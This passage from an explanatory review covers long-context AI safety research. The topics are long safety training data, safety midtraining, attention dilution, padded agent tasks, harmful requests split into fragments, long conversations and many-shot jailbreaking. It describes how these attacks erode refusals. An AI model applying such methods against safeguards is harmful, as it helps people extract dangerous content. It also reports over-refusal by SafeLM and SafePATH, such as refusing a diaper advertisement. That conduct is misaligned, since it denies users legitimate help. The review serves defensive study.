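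- In five tasks, the context is harmless and the risk lies in the question. In one of them, 10 to 30 everyday conversations come before a conversation that leads towards something harmful. Others pair legal, medical or misleading questions with reference texts.
- In two tasks, the team planted harmful statements at varying depths in a long document.
- In the remaining task, the whole context is harmful. It contains 10 to 200 dialogues in which an assistant misbehaves, and the example ends with a safe reply.

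The accompanying test, LongSafetyBench, has about 1,000 questions averaging 41,900 tokens. Five of its ten tasks also appear in the training set. One of the five new tasks gives the model a crime novel and asks how the culprit committed the crime and could escape the law. Each question typically has four possible replies, and the model's choice is the option letter it gives the highest probability. The safe-response score is the percentage of questions on which the model chooses the safe reply, so random choices would score about 25.

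This format makes scoring simple and repeatable, but a model that can pick a refusal from a list may still write the harmful answer when it replies freely. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

They fine-tuned six chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, using a maximum length of 32K tokens. Training ran for 1,000 steps of eight examples, so each model saw at most 8,000 examples. In the two models they tracked, most of the improvement came in the first 400 steps. All six models became safer on the test at 32K, with gains ranging from 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B to 15.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. Average scores on general tests rose slightly.

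### How much of the gain short data can provide

To separate the effect of length from that of content, the team made a short version of the training set, with the same questions and replies but without the long contexts. It then trained two of the models on the short version, on the long version, and on two standard sets of short safety data, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. In each case, it mixed the safety data in equal parts with LongAlign, a collection of ordinary long-context tasks. These are the safe-response scores at 32K:

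| Safety data, mixed with LongAlign | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.19 | 51.44 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.70 | 52.26 |
| BeaverTails | 46.40 | 50.80 |
| Short version of the new set | 50.40 | 59.06 |
| Long version of the new set | 54.50 | 63.68 |

The short version of the new safety set produced 64% of the long version's gain on Llama and 62% on Qwen. Huang and colleagues stress the remaining gap and conclude that short safety data and general long-context training are not enough for long-context safety. This fits the results for HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, which changed the scores by between −0.6 and +3.2 points, but it is too pessimistic about short data in general. Switching from a standard safety set to the short version of the new one helped about as much as adding the long contexts, or more. Some of that advantage may come from familiarity, since half of the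 test tasks also appear in the new training set.

Short data might do even better in a fairer comparison, because removing the contexts also removed content that the tasks depend on. One task is to identify the crimes a character has committed from statements scattered through a long document, and the question makes little sense without that document. In the many-shot task, the harmful dialogues are the attack, so an example without them no longer trains the model to withstand it. A better short version would keep the harmful passages and remove only the harmless text around them.

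The results on short prompts also suggest that the short version lost something besides length. On SALAD-Bench's set of short harmful requests in the form of attacks, the long version raised Llama's safety score from 5.9 to 33.7, but the short version raised it only to 13.8. Qwen's results were similar. If the short version's only problem were a mismatch between training length and test length, it should have scored higher than the long version on these prompts.

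However, half of the short version's training mixture was LongAlign, which is long-context data. A developer whose model still has a window of 8,000 tokens can't use most of LongAlign until after the extension. The comparison has no run with LongAlign alone, but LongAlign probably contributed little by itself, because the scores changed little when the team combined it with HH-RLHF or BeaverTails.

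The gap between the two versions, 4.1 points on Llama and 4.6 on Qwen, is not large for a test of about 1,000 questions, where each score has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points. Whether the training mix includes LongAlign also matters about as much as the choice of version. Llama scored 50.57 when trained on the long version without LongAlign, almost the same as with the short version plus LongAlign. Qwen scored 66.52 without LongAlign, higher than with either version plus LongAlign. So long examples probably do help, but the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much.

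### Beyond the training length

Huang and colleagues also tested the six models at 64K and 128K tokens, two and four times the maximum length in their training. The table gives safe-response scores before and after training on the long version alone:

| Model | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2 → 50.6 | 48.8 → 52.2 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.8 → 52.2 | 44.3 → 51.9 | 43.7 → 52.1 |
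| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4 → 66.5 | 49.8 → 64.8 | 49.6 → 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.7 → 42.8 | 37.4 → 44.9 | 37.3 → 45.5 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 40.9 → 47.2 | 40.2 → 46.2 | 40.4 → 46.0 |
| InternLM3-8B | 48.4 → 56.3 | 48.8 → 56.0 | 49.2 → 56.7 |

In five of the six models, the gain at 128K was about as large as the gain at 32K, or larger. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, the model UltraLong started from, which gained 7.4 points at 32K but only 1.4 at 128K.

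The 64K and 128K settings may differ less than they appear to. The 32K setting was a limit, and the team cut longer questions to fit it. If 64K and 128K are also limits, most questions would be identical in both settings, because the average question has only 41,900 tokens. That would explain why the last two columns barely differ.

The gains carried over to new kinds of task. On the five tasks missing from the training set, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 44.9 to 56.9 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 46.4 to 69.4, larger gains than on the tasks in the training set. The models seem to have learned a general preference for the safe option, which is a hopeful sign for transfer. The gains could also mean that the models became more cautious overall. The general tests would hardly show this, because their exam questions and ordinary long-document tasks give a model little reason to refuse.

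Huang and colleagues report scores at 64K and 128K only for the long version. The short version's scores at those lengths would be the most useful figures for a developer who trains on short texts and then extends the window.

### The missing comparison of the two orders

All six models already had context windows of tens of thousands of tokens when their developers began safety training. The *LongSafety* experiments therefore provide evidence about how long safety data should be, but not about whether a developer should extend the window before or after training on it.

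Qwen2.5-7B comes close to the reverse order by accident. According to Yang and colleagues, it had trained only on sequences of up to 32K tokens, and it handles longer inputs with methods that need no training, such as dual chunk attention. Inputs of 64K and 128K were therefore longer than those in its pretraining and safety training. Its safe-response score was about two points lower at 128K than at 32K, both before and after the new safety data. This is mildly encouraging for extensions that don't change the weights, though there is doubt about how long the questions really were. The result does not cover extensions that involve further training.

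A direct test would apply the same safety training to two copies of a model, one before its context window is extended and the other after, and then compare their replies to harmful requests in long inputs. No published study appears to have done this.

*Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to testing this. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048, then extended the window to 16,384 in a second stage of 50 billion tokens. They added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the text. They then had each model choose between two actions in a series of short scenarios. Adding the documents throughout both stages cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and adding them only in the second stage produced most of that benefit.

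A developer could therefore teach good behaviour during the extension and lose little by not starting sooner. But the models that received the documents throughout were still receiving them while the window grew, so the experiment did not test whether alignment learned at 2,048 tokens survives an extension that does nothing to maintain it. It also did not test long inputs, because the scenarios were single questions.

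At least one developer has added safety data before extending the context window. *JT-Safe* (2025) describes a model whose pretraining started with a window of 4,096 tokens. The second stage added text with safety annotations to a mixture of 1.5 trillion tokens, and the third extended the window to 32,768 using 200 billion tokens. During the extension, the team kept the data proportions unchanged and cut the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value. Both choices should help the model retain what it learned earlier, but a company extending someone else's chat model can copy them only in part, because it rarely has the original safety data.

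### Teaching safety before post-training

Other researchers have moved safety training to an earlier stage, hoping that later training will damage it less. This might also help refusals carry over to long inputs along with the model's other abilities, if the model declines harmful requests using the same knowledge and reasoning it uses for other tasks.

Much of this work takes place in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) defines alignment midtraining as training a pretrained model on documents with alignment-relevant content, written like ordinary pretraining text and not as chats. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, use a mixture of such documents and chat examples. They start with 185,000 prompts, most of them ordinary and some harmful. For each prompt, the pretrained model writes a structured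 document that sets out the user's goal, the relevant facts, the possible consequences of answering and the best way to respond. It then writes its reasoning and an answer. A larger model filters out poor examples, and the original model trains on the rest, about 200 million tokens.

Before any post-training, this mid-training reduced the average success rate of harmful requests and jailbreaks against Qwen3-4B from 34.1% to 6.6%. Fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 examples with no safety content then raised the rate only to 7.6%, while an ordinary Qwen3-4B had a rate of 13.6% after the same kind of fine-tuning. The difference was larger with reinforcement learning. Leaving out all safety prompts and rewards lowered the ordinary model's safety score by 13.2 points compared with a run that included them, but lowered the mid-trained model's score by only 1.4 points.

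The training stage at which the model received the data seems to matter a great deal. The success rate was 22.8% when Zhao and colleagues used the reasoning examples for ordinary fine-tuning, and 7.5% when they used the same examples for midtraining.

*Safety Mid-Training* does not test long inputs, however. Its nine safety benchmarks consist of direct harmful requests and jailbreak prompts of ordinary length. It also does not extend the context window after the midtraining. Qwen3's pretraining already ends with long sequences, so the safety training came after the extension, which is the usual order. The training that followed the midtraining was also light, with 10,000 examples for fine-tuning and 5,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. A window extension disturbs a model differently, through long documents and a new position encoding.

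A company that starts from a published model may be able to transfer safe behaviour to it from another model that learned such behaviour early. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used SafeLM, the 1.7-billion-weight model from *Safety Pretraining*, as a teacher. The student model writes a reply to a safety prompt. At each token, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The student is therefore corrected on its own replies, including bad ones that the teacher would never have written.

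Shang and colleagues then gave the models the same safety post-training and fine-tuned them on primary-school maths problems. After fine-tuning, the success rate of harmful requests rose by 5.0 percentage points in a student model with 1.7 billion weights, compared with 11.6 points in a model that had only the post-training. The method also improved larger models from another family, including Llama-3-8B, the pretrained version of the chat model that Gradient and ProLong extended. A company planning a similar extension could add this kind of safety before lengthening the window. The evidence that this safety lasts again comes from short prompts and a short round of fine-tuning.

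Early safety training can have drawbacks. SafeLM averaged 27.4% on three tests of general ability, against 48.2% for the student model that learned from it. Researchers also disagree about whether SafeLM refuses too much. *Safety Pretraining* found no over-refusal on a set of harmless requests about sensitive topics. But *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that SafeLM refused to use a Shakespearean style for a trip to Japan, calling it inappropriate, and refused to help design a diaper advertisement because it involved children's products. A model that reacts to single words in this way might refuse even more often when it reads long documents, which contain many more words that could trigger a refusal.

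## How refusals change in long inputs that contain no attack

A model that refuses a harmful request sent alone may still answer it when harmless text surrounds it. A common explanation, called dilution, is that each passage, including the harmful request, gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the input grows.

### How added text dilutes attention

A model turns attention scores into weights with a function called softmax, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. The share of attention that goes to a request is therefore

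share = (sum of e^score over the request's tokens) / (sum of e^score over all tokens)

Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens, each scoring 5 points higher than a filler token. Since e⁵ is about 148, each of these tokens weighs as much as 148 filler tokens, and the whole request weighs as much as 7,400.

| Filler tokens | Calculation | Attention on the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7,400 / 8,400 | 88% |
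| 100,000 | 7,400 / 107,400 | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 7,400 / 1,007,400 | 0.7% |

The request would need a lead of about 12 points instead of 5 to keep its 88% share among a million filler tokens. Real models have many attention heads, which each compute their own scores, and the lead may well be that large in some of them. Some extension methods also help. YaRN sharpens attention by multiplying the scores, and doubling every score in this example would raise the request's share among a million filler tokens from 0.7% to 52%.

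Sharpening attention does not favor the request over other text that scores as highly. Ten other 50-token passages with the same scores would take as much attention as 74,000 tokens of filler, and the request would get at most an eleventh of the total, however sharp the attention.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) compared how neutral filler and similar, sometimes conflicting statements affect recall in small open models. Each input contained one statement that gave a four-digit code for a common noun, such as "river", and ended by asking for that code. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights answered correctly at least 96% of the time. When Liu filled the same space with similar statements about codes, some of which gave a different code for the same noun, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

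Liu also measured attention in the eight heads that put the most weight on the correct statement. Across five models, the share of these heads' attention on that statement fell from 51–77% in a short input to 17–31% among competing statements. The Qwen model's performance declined little until the share fell to about 35%, then dropped steeply. If refusals behave the same way, a model could seem safe at every length a developer tests but fail at slightly longer ones.

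However, the models in this experiment had at most 3 billion weights, and the closing question specified exactly what to find. To refuse, a model has to recognise harm, often while working on another task. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) come closer to that situation in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They mixed toxic, offensive or hateful sentences with harmless ones, numbered them all, and asked three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights to list the harmful ones. As the prompts grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens, the models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences. They were generally better at finding sentences near the beginning, and those where the abuse was open rather than implied.

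Some of this loss may be better calibration. When the models judged sentences one at a time, they often flagged 60–70% as harmful, far more than really were, which made it hard to miss a harmful one. When they judged sentences in a list, they flagged closer to the true number. However, these models had explicit instructions to look for harm, unlike a model summarising someone's paperwork. Guard models do have such instructions, but *LongGuard* (2026) reports that developers have tested them almost entirely on short text.

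Dilution also can't fully explain why a model gives a detailed answer to a harmful request, because the model must have attended to the request well enough to answer it. Dilution makes a model more dangerous only if it weakens refusals more than it weakens the ability to help.

### Harmful requests about real documents

Lu and colleagues' *LongSafety* contains 1,543 harmful requests about real documents. Annotators searched the web with keywords such as "fraud" and "self-harm", built each document from the text of one or more pages, and wrote instructions likely to draw an unsafe answer. One instruction was to summarize methods for obtaining personal information for illegal use. The documents average 5,424 words, or roughly 7,200 tokens.

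The team tested 16 models, most released in 2024, on each instruction alone and then with its document. All 16 had lower safety scores with the documents. The table shows seven of the models, and its last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Instruction alone: safe | With document: both answers safe | With document: highest possible share of safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 88.9% |
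| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.2% | 31.3% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.6% | 25.9% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 56.7% |

The scores for long and short cases are not directly comparable. Each model answered every long case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. A long case counted as safe only if both answers were safe, while a short case needed only one safe answer. A model that answered safely 80% of the time, independently in each position, would score 64% on the long cases.

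The last column is based on the most generous assumption, that every long case that failed still had one safe answer out of two. Even then, at most 56.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's long answers were safe, so at least 17 points of its drop are not due to the scoring. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the scoring could explain nearly all of the difference. For six of the 16 models, including Llama-3.1-70B, the scoring could explain all of it, but only if the two answers disagreed implausibly often.

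The document also changes the task. When it is missing, a model asked to summarise or rewrite it can give a safe answer just by asking for the text. When it is included, it may supply harmful details that the model would otherwise have had to produce from memory. On average, the models were safe in 46.3% of long question-answering cases but in fewer than 30% of cases that involved summarising, rewriting, brainstorming or writing something new.

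Lu and colleagues ran two smaller experiments to separate the effects of content and length. In the first, they replaced the documents in 400 cases with random words or with documents about a different safety issue, keeping the length constant. All four models in this experiment were least safe with the original, relevant documents. Random words and off-topic documents had similar effects. The differences between the three kinds of text were small for the Llama 3.1 models and larger for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

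In the second experiment, the team shortened 200 long documents to various lengths, keeping the most relevant paragraphs each time. The two GPT models' safety dropped sharply with the first 500 words and barely changed after that. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. The GPT results resemble what Liu found in retrieval, where content matters much more than length, but length does seem to matter for Llama.

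Llama-3.1-8B, the model that UltraLong extends, therefore already handled harmful requests about documents badly before that extension, at lengths that fit in an 8,192-token window.

### Agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

Agents are models that carry out tasks by using tools such as web search and email. Their inputs can become very long because the results of each step usually stay in the context window. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested four models as agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless tasks with simulated tools. They used the easiest version of the tasks, with step-by-step instructions, so that any loss of skill would come from the added text. This table shows what happened when they placed random tokens after the task:

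| Model and window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, 1M | About 5% without padding, about 40% at 200K | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast, 2M | About 80% without padding, about 10% or 40% at 200K | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 128K | Slightly fewer up to 50K, then a jump near the limit of the window | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5, 400K | Very high, with no decline up to 150K | Stable up to 10K, not tested further |

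The paper reports a large drop in Grok 4 Fast's refusals with 200K tokens of padding, but its figures differ. The abstract puts the refusal rate at about 10%, while the main text says it fell to half its original level, which would be about 40%.

With the same kind of padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused more often and Grok 4 Fast refused less often, and both changes are hard to interpret. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals increased as its performance fell, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. With 800K tokens of padding, it refused less often again while its performance continued to decline. Grok 4 Fast could not complete even harmless tasks at 200K tokens, so its attempts at harmful ones posed little danger at that length.

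Grok's behaviour at shorter lengths is potentially more worrying, because it refused less often while it could still do the work. Its refusals began to decline after 5K tokens, but its performance on harmless tasks did not collapse until somewhere between 50K and 100K. However, its scores on harmful tasks stayed close to the unpadded result, so this experiment does not show that padding made it much more useful for those tasks.

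The kind of padding mattered too. GPT-4.1-nano completed the fewest harmful tasks when the padding consisted of other task descriptions, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore them. Random tokens reduced completion less, and passages from Wikipedia or fiction reduced it least. This roughly fits the idea that padding competes with the task for attention, since other task descriptions resemble the real task more closely than those passages do. Performance also fell more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after, perhaps because the instructions were then closer to the point where the model began working.

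A small share of the refusals came only after the agent had made at least one tool call. Longer inputs increased this share, especially for Grok 4 Fast. In a chat, refusing halfway through an answer may still prevent most of the harm, but an agent that refuses after a tool call may already have collected someone's personal information.

These results cover only four models, and the companies that provided access may have added their own filters. Still, GPT-5's steady refusals are good evidence that adding up to 150K tokens of meaningless text doesn't necessarily weaken a model's refusals.

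### Requests that are stated outright and aims that must be inferred

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Fu and colleagues who studied suffix attacks, tested more recent models in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* Their experiment separates finding a harmful request from recognising its purpose. They took 100 plainly harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and presented each in four ways. The control condition kept the whole request in one place. The other three split it into two, three or four pieces, none of which stated the full aim. The model had to combine the pieces, and in the four-piece version it also had to work out an unstated link between them.

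The team presented the material alone or scattered through old books to make inputs of 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. Every prompt ended with the same neutral instruction to describe the procedure. Across 15 models, the share of safe answers to requests stated outright averaged 100% without filler, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%, but Gemini 3 Flash fell to 72% at 16,000 tokens and 55% at 64,000.

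These averages look far better than those in Lu and colleagues' benchmark, partly because Fu and colleagues' test is easier. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 64.2% to 37.1% when Lu and colleagues added documents, but only from 100% to 97% when Fu and colleagues added 64,000 tokens of text from books. The newer test uses more blatant requests, and its filler is unrelated to them. Its scoring is also more lenient, because an answer counts as unsafe only if it receives the top score of 5 for fulfilling the harmful aim, so partial help counts as safe. Gemini 3 Flash still did badly on this test, although it is a much newer model than GPT-4o mini.

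Models did much worse when they had to infer the aim. In this table, the figures for inferred aims are averages over the three divided versions:

| Model | Stated outright, 64K | Inferred, no filler | Inferred, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 44% | 60% |
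| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 27% | 6% |
| Average of all 15 models | 95% | 55% | 42% |

Dividing the request lowered scores by an average of 45 points with no filler, and adding 64,000 tokens of text lowered them by another 13. The added length affected some models greatly, such as GPT-oss-120b, and others very little. Qwen3-Next-80B became safer as the input grew.

Simple dilution can't explain these failures. Fu and colleagues also wrote harmless counterparts to the requests and split them up the same way. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b combined the pieces correctly in 95–100% of the harmless cases but gave safe answers in only 40–53% of the harmful ones. The model could evidently find and combine scattered information, but it often did not treat the resulting request as one to refuse.

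Models gave safer answers when they had more time to reason. At 64,000 tokens, the share of safe answers from GPT-oss-120b rose from 12% with low reasoning effort to 40% with medium effort and 63% with high effort. At 16,000 tokens, the written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b showed that 72.7% of all its low-effort responses were unsafe ones in which it had combined the pieces without recognising the harm. High effort reduced this to 13%. A developer could therefore recover some safety after an extension without new training, but would have to pay for the extra reasoning on every request.

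Additional safety training can make a model refuse more harmless requests. Fu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with two versions that other researchers had trained to be safer. The safer of the two, SafePATH, gave safe answers to 82.3% of the divided requests, compared with 34.2% for the original model. But it also refused 41.2% of harmless prompts on a test of over-refusal, up from 1.6%. Both versions gave only safe answers when the request was stated outright, so a test with ordinary harmful requests would have missed their remaining failures on divided ones.

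Deliberately splitting up a request is an attack, so these results are partly about resistance to attacks. The same difficulty arises without an attacker when a person's intentions emerge over many messages.

### Long conversations

In a long conversation, the text around a risky message includes the model's own earlier replies. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages.

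OpenAI has since developed several tests for this problem. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes long test conversations based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in longer conversations. When users asked for self-harm instructions, the October version of GPT-5 was also safer than its predecessor and remained safe more reliably as the conversations grew longer.

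Later progress was uneven. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on difficult mental health conversations. These tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. They show whether a new model can recover from those replies, but because the earlier turns are fixed, they can't show whether it would have given bad replies itself.

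OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a test without this limitation. A simulated user responds to what the model writes, and OpenAI judges every reply instead of only the last. In conversations about self-harm, 84.5% of GPT-5.1 Instant's replies complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 92.0% for GPT-5.2 Instant and 91.1% for GPT-5.3 Instant. In conversations about emotional reliance, compliance rose from 95.2% for GPT-5.2 Instant to 99.2% for GPT-5.3 Instant.

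A per-reply rate can make a long conversation seem safer than it is. If each reply independently had a 91.1% chance of containing no violation, only about 16% of conversations with 20 replies would be free of violations. The real figure is probably higher because violations tend to cluster in the same conversations. The scores also do not describe typical use, because OpenAI made the simulated users adversarial.

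OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that new training improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it does not give the rates behind these percentages. It also describes safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations when there is a serious safety concern. Such a summary could also counter dilution within a single long conversation, because it would restate the important facts close to the current message.

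So far the work covers only self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. This leaves open whether training a model to notice one kind of emerging risk makes it more alert to others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, released in September, improved significantly in conversations about self-harm and violence where usually no single message reveals a harmful intention.

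OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at retaining instructions over long agent runs, and that training one model to retain them kept it aligned for longer. Together with the results on sensitive conversations, this suggests that developers can reduce the loss of safety in long contexts by training directly against it.

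Safety declines much further when a user keeps pressing for a harmful answer. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models on two harmful requests, with a second copy of each model playing the persistent user. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% for the first reply to 38–61% for the sixth and 15–44% for the fifty-first.

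This kind of pressure is a crude attack, and two requests are a narrow basis for general conclusions. The results are still relevant to ordinary conversations because, in the longer exchanges, the model's replies kept getting worse even though an automatic classifier generally rated the simulated user's messages as less harmful over time. The classifier may have missed harmful aims in mild wording. But Salmani and Lewis suggest that the conversation history was partly responsible, because once a model has given in, its unsafe replies remain in the context window and may make further unsafe replies more likely.

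## Why many bad examples in one prompt can outweigh safety training

If a model's own unsafe replies make further ones more likely, as Salmani and Lewis suggested, an attacker can supply fake ones. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker invents many exchanges in which the assistant misbehaves, called shots, and puts the real request after them. Unlike a suffix attack, this needs no search program, only a context window long enough to hold the shots.

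### The attack and its first results

Anthropic made the attack public on 2 April 2024 in a research paper and a short summary, both titled *Many-shot jailbreaking*. According to the summary, the company had already briefed other AI developers and added some protections to its own systems. Other researchers had earlier tried the idea with a handful of examples, which safety-trained models could generally withstand. Newer, longer context windows had room for hundreds or thousands of examples.

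In the paper, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, report experiments mostly on Claude 2.0, with three kinds of question:

- requests that break the usage policies of AI companies, for example about deception or violence
- yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism
- harmless questions, which the assistant in the examples answers with insults

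On the harmful requests, the attack never worked with 5 examples and worked consistently, though not every time, with 256. In one test with 205 examples, it succeeded 61% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the team surrounded the prompt with warnings. The rate of harmful replies was still rising at the longest prompts, which had about 70,000 tokens. Insults took fewer examples. About 8 examples produced insults in half of the replies, and 256 produced them in more than 90%.

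The team also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on the yes-or-no questions about psychopathy. Around 128 examples were enough to make all of them, and Claude 2.0, adopt the bad answers. Llama 2's window was only 4,096 tokens, so even a short window can hold a many-shot attack if each example is a brief question and a one-word answer.

Harmful instructions take more space. If the 70,000-token prompts contained 256 examples, each example averaged about 270 tokens. An 8,000-token window, like that of the first Llama 3 models, fits about 30 examples of that size. Extending it to a million tokens makes room for about 3,700.

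A separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench. With 128 examples, it succeeded on 31% of the requests. HarmBench had tested several other attacks on Claude 2.0, and the best of these, PAIR, had succeeded on 2%. Combining the many-shot attack with other jailbreaks raised its success rate to about 40%.

The examples don't have to be about the same subject as the final request. When Anil and colleagues asked for help with deception after examples that were all about discrimination, the attack failed. But the attack worked about as well as with matching examples when they drew the examples from every category except deception. In most other categories, mismatched examples were less effective than matching ones, but their effect still grew steadily with their number. The model seems to pick up a general rule that this assistant helps with anything,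 but only from varied examples. An attacker can therefore ask for dangerous knowledge without having any to put in the examples.

The basic attack needed API access, because chat products such as ChatGPT did not let users insert invented turns into a conversation.

### The power law

Counting harmful replies is a crude way to follow a trend, because a model that complies once in a billion attempts and one that complies once in ten thousand will both look perfectly safe in a test of a few hundred requests. Anil and colleagues therefore also used a finer measure. They took harmful answers written in advance and computed how likely the model was to produce each one, word for word, after *n* examples. They then took the logarithm of each probability, reversed its sign and averaged over many requests. A value of zero means that the model is certain to give the answer, and higher values mean that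 it is less likely to. On all three kinds of question, the results followed a power law:

average negative log-probability = *C* · *n*^(−α) + *K*

*C* sets the starting level, which the paper calls the intercept. The exponent α, or slope, determines how fast the protection falls as examples are added. *K* is a floor that the curve cannot go below, however many examples are added. When *K* = 0, the curve is a straight line on a log-log plot.

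This table uses invented numbers to show how the law works, with α set to 0.3 and *K* to 0. Each figure in brackets is the probability that a single request would have at that value.

| Examples | *C* = 10 | *C* = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 (1 in 22,000) | 15.0 (1 in 3.3 million) |
| 5 | 6.2 (1 in 480) | 9.3 (1 in 10,000) |
| 256 | 1.9 (15%) | 2.8 (6%) |
| 990 | 1.3 (28%) | 1.9 (15%) |
| 3,700 | 0.9 (43%) | 1.3 (28%) |

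Suppose that safety training raises *C* from 10 to 15. With one example in the prompt, the harmful answer becomes about 150 times less likely, so a test on short prompts would show a large improvement. But an attacker can cancel this improvement by using about 990 examples instead of 256. In general, multiplying *C* by *f* multiplies the number of examples needed by *f*^(1/α), which is 3.9 when *f* is 1.5.

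By the same arithmetic, a window eight times longer has room for eight times as many examples, which cancels a 1.87-fold rise in *C*, since 8^0.3 is 1.87. Going from 8,000 tokens to a million, as Gradient did with Llama 3, cancels a 4.3-fold rise. To make up for that extension, a developer who started with *C* = 10 would have to raise it to 43. At that value, the chance of the harmful answer after one example is about one in four billion billion.

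Lowering the slope, α, would help far more. If α were 0.1, the same extension would cancel only a 1.6-fold rise in *C*. But Anthropic's further training raised *C* and barely changed α.

Attackers can also lower *C*. When Anil and colleagues added another known jailbreak to each example, harmful answers became more likely at every prompt length they tested. If such a combination lowered *C* by a third, the attacker would need only about a quarter as many examples. Changing the format of the examples, such as by translating them or swapping the speakers' labels, also altered the starting level but not the slope. These changes seemed to make the attack somewhat stronger, possibly because safety training had not covered such formats.

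Larger models learned faster from the examples. When the team compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, the larger ones had steeper slopes, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. This is worrying because larger models could also do more harm. But size may not always affect the slope. In an appendix, the team fitted curves for an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights. A formula in which size changes only the floor, and not the slope, fitted well for questions about common misconceptions and school maths, but not for the psychopathy questions.

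### Why an average of logarithms is not a success rate

A value of 1.9 corresponds to a success rate of 15% (e^(−1.9) ≈ 0.15) only if every request has the same probability.

Suppose a test has two requests, and the model gives the harmful answer to the first with a probability of 90% and to the second with a probability of 0.01%. The average rate of harmful answers is 45%. The negative log-probabilities are 0.11 and 9.21, which average 4.66, and converting that average back to a probability, e^(−4.66), gives less than 1%. If more examples raise the second probability to 1%, the average rate of harmful answers rises only from 45.0% to 45.5%, but the average negative log-probability falls by about half, to 2.36, which looks like a large loss of safety.

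Converting the average logarithm into a probability tends to underestimate the danger, because the result can never be higher than the true average probability. The result also covers only one exact wording of the harmful answer, and a model can express the same content in many other ways. For the harmful requests in Anil and colleagues' experiments, the negative log-probabilities ranged from about 400 to 560. A probability of e^(−400) would mean that the answer never appears, yet Claude 2.0 was giving harmful replies to such requests in different words. The calculated probability comes close to the actual rate of harmful replies only for yes-or-no questions, where the answer is a single word.

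The loss of safety may also be smaller than a falling curve suggests. The examples and the final answer came from the same source, so they were probably similar in style and length. Some of the fall may have happened because the model was learning how such answers are written, rather than becoming more willing to give one.

### Why in-context learning might follow a power law

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on six tests unrelated to harm, including logic puzzles, trivia and common-sense questions. As the number of worked examples grew, correct answers became more likely according to a power law. This suggests that the attack uses the model's ordinary ability to learn from a prompt. If so, developers can't simply remove that ability, because people want long windows partly to give a model many examples.

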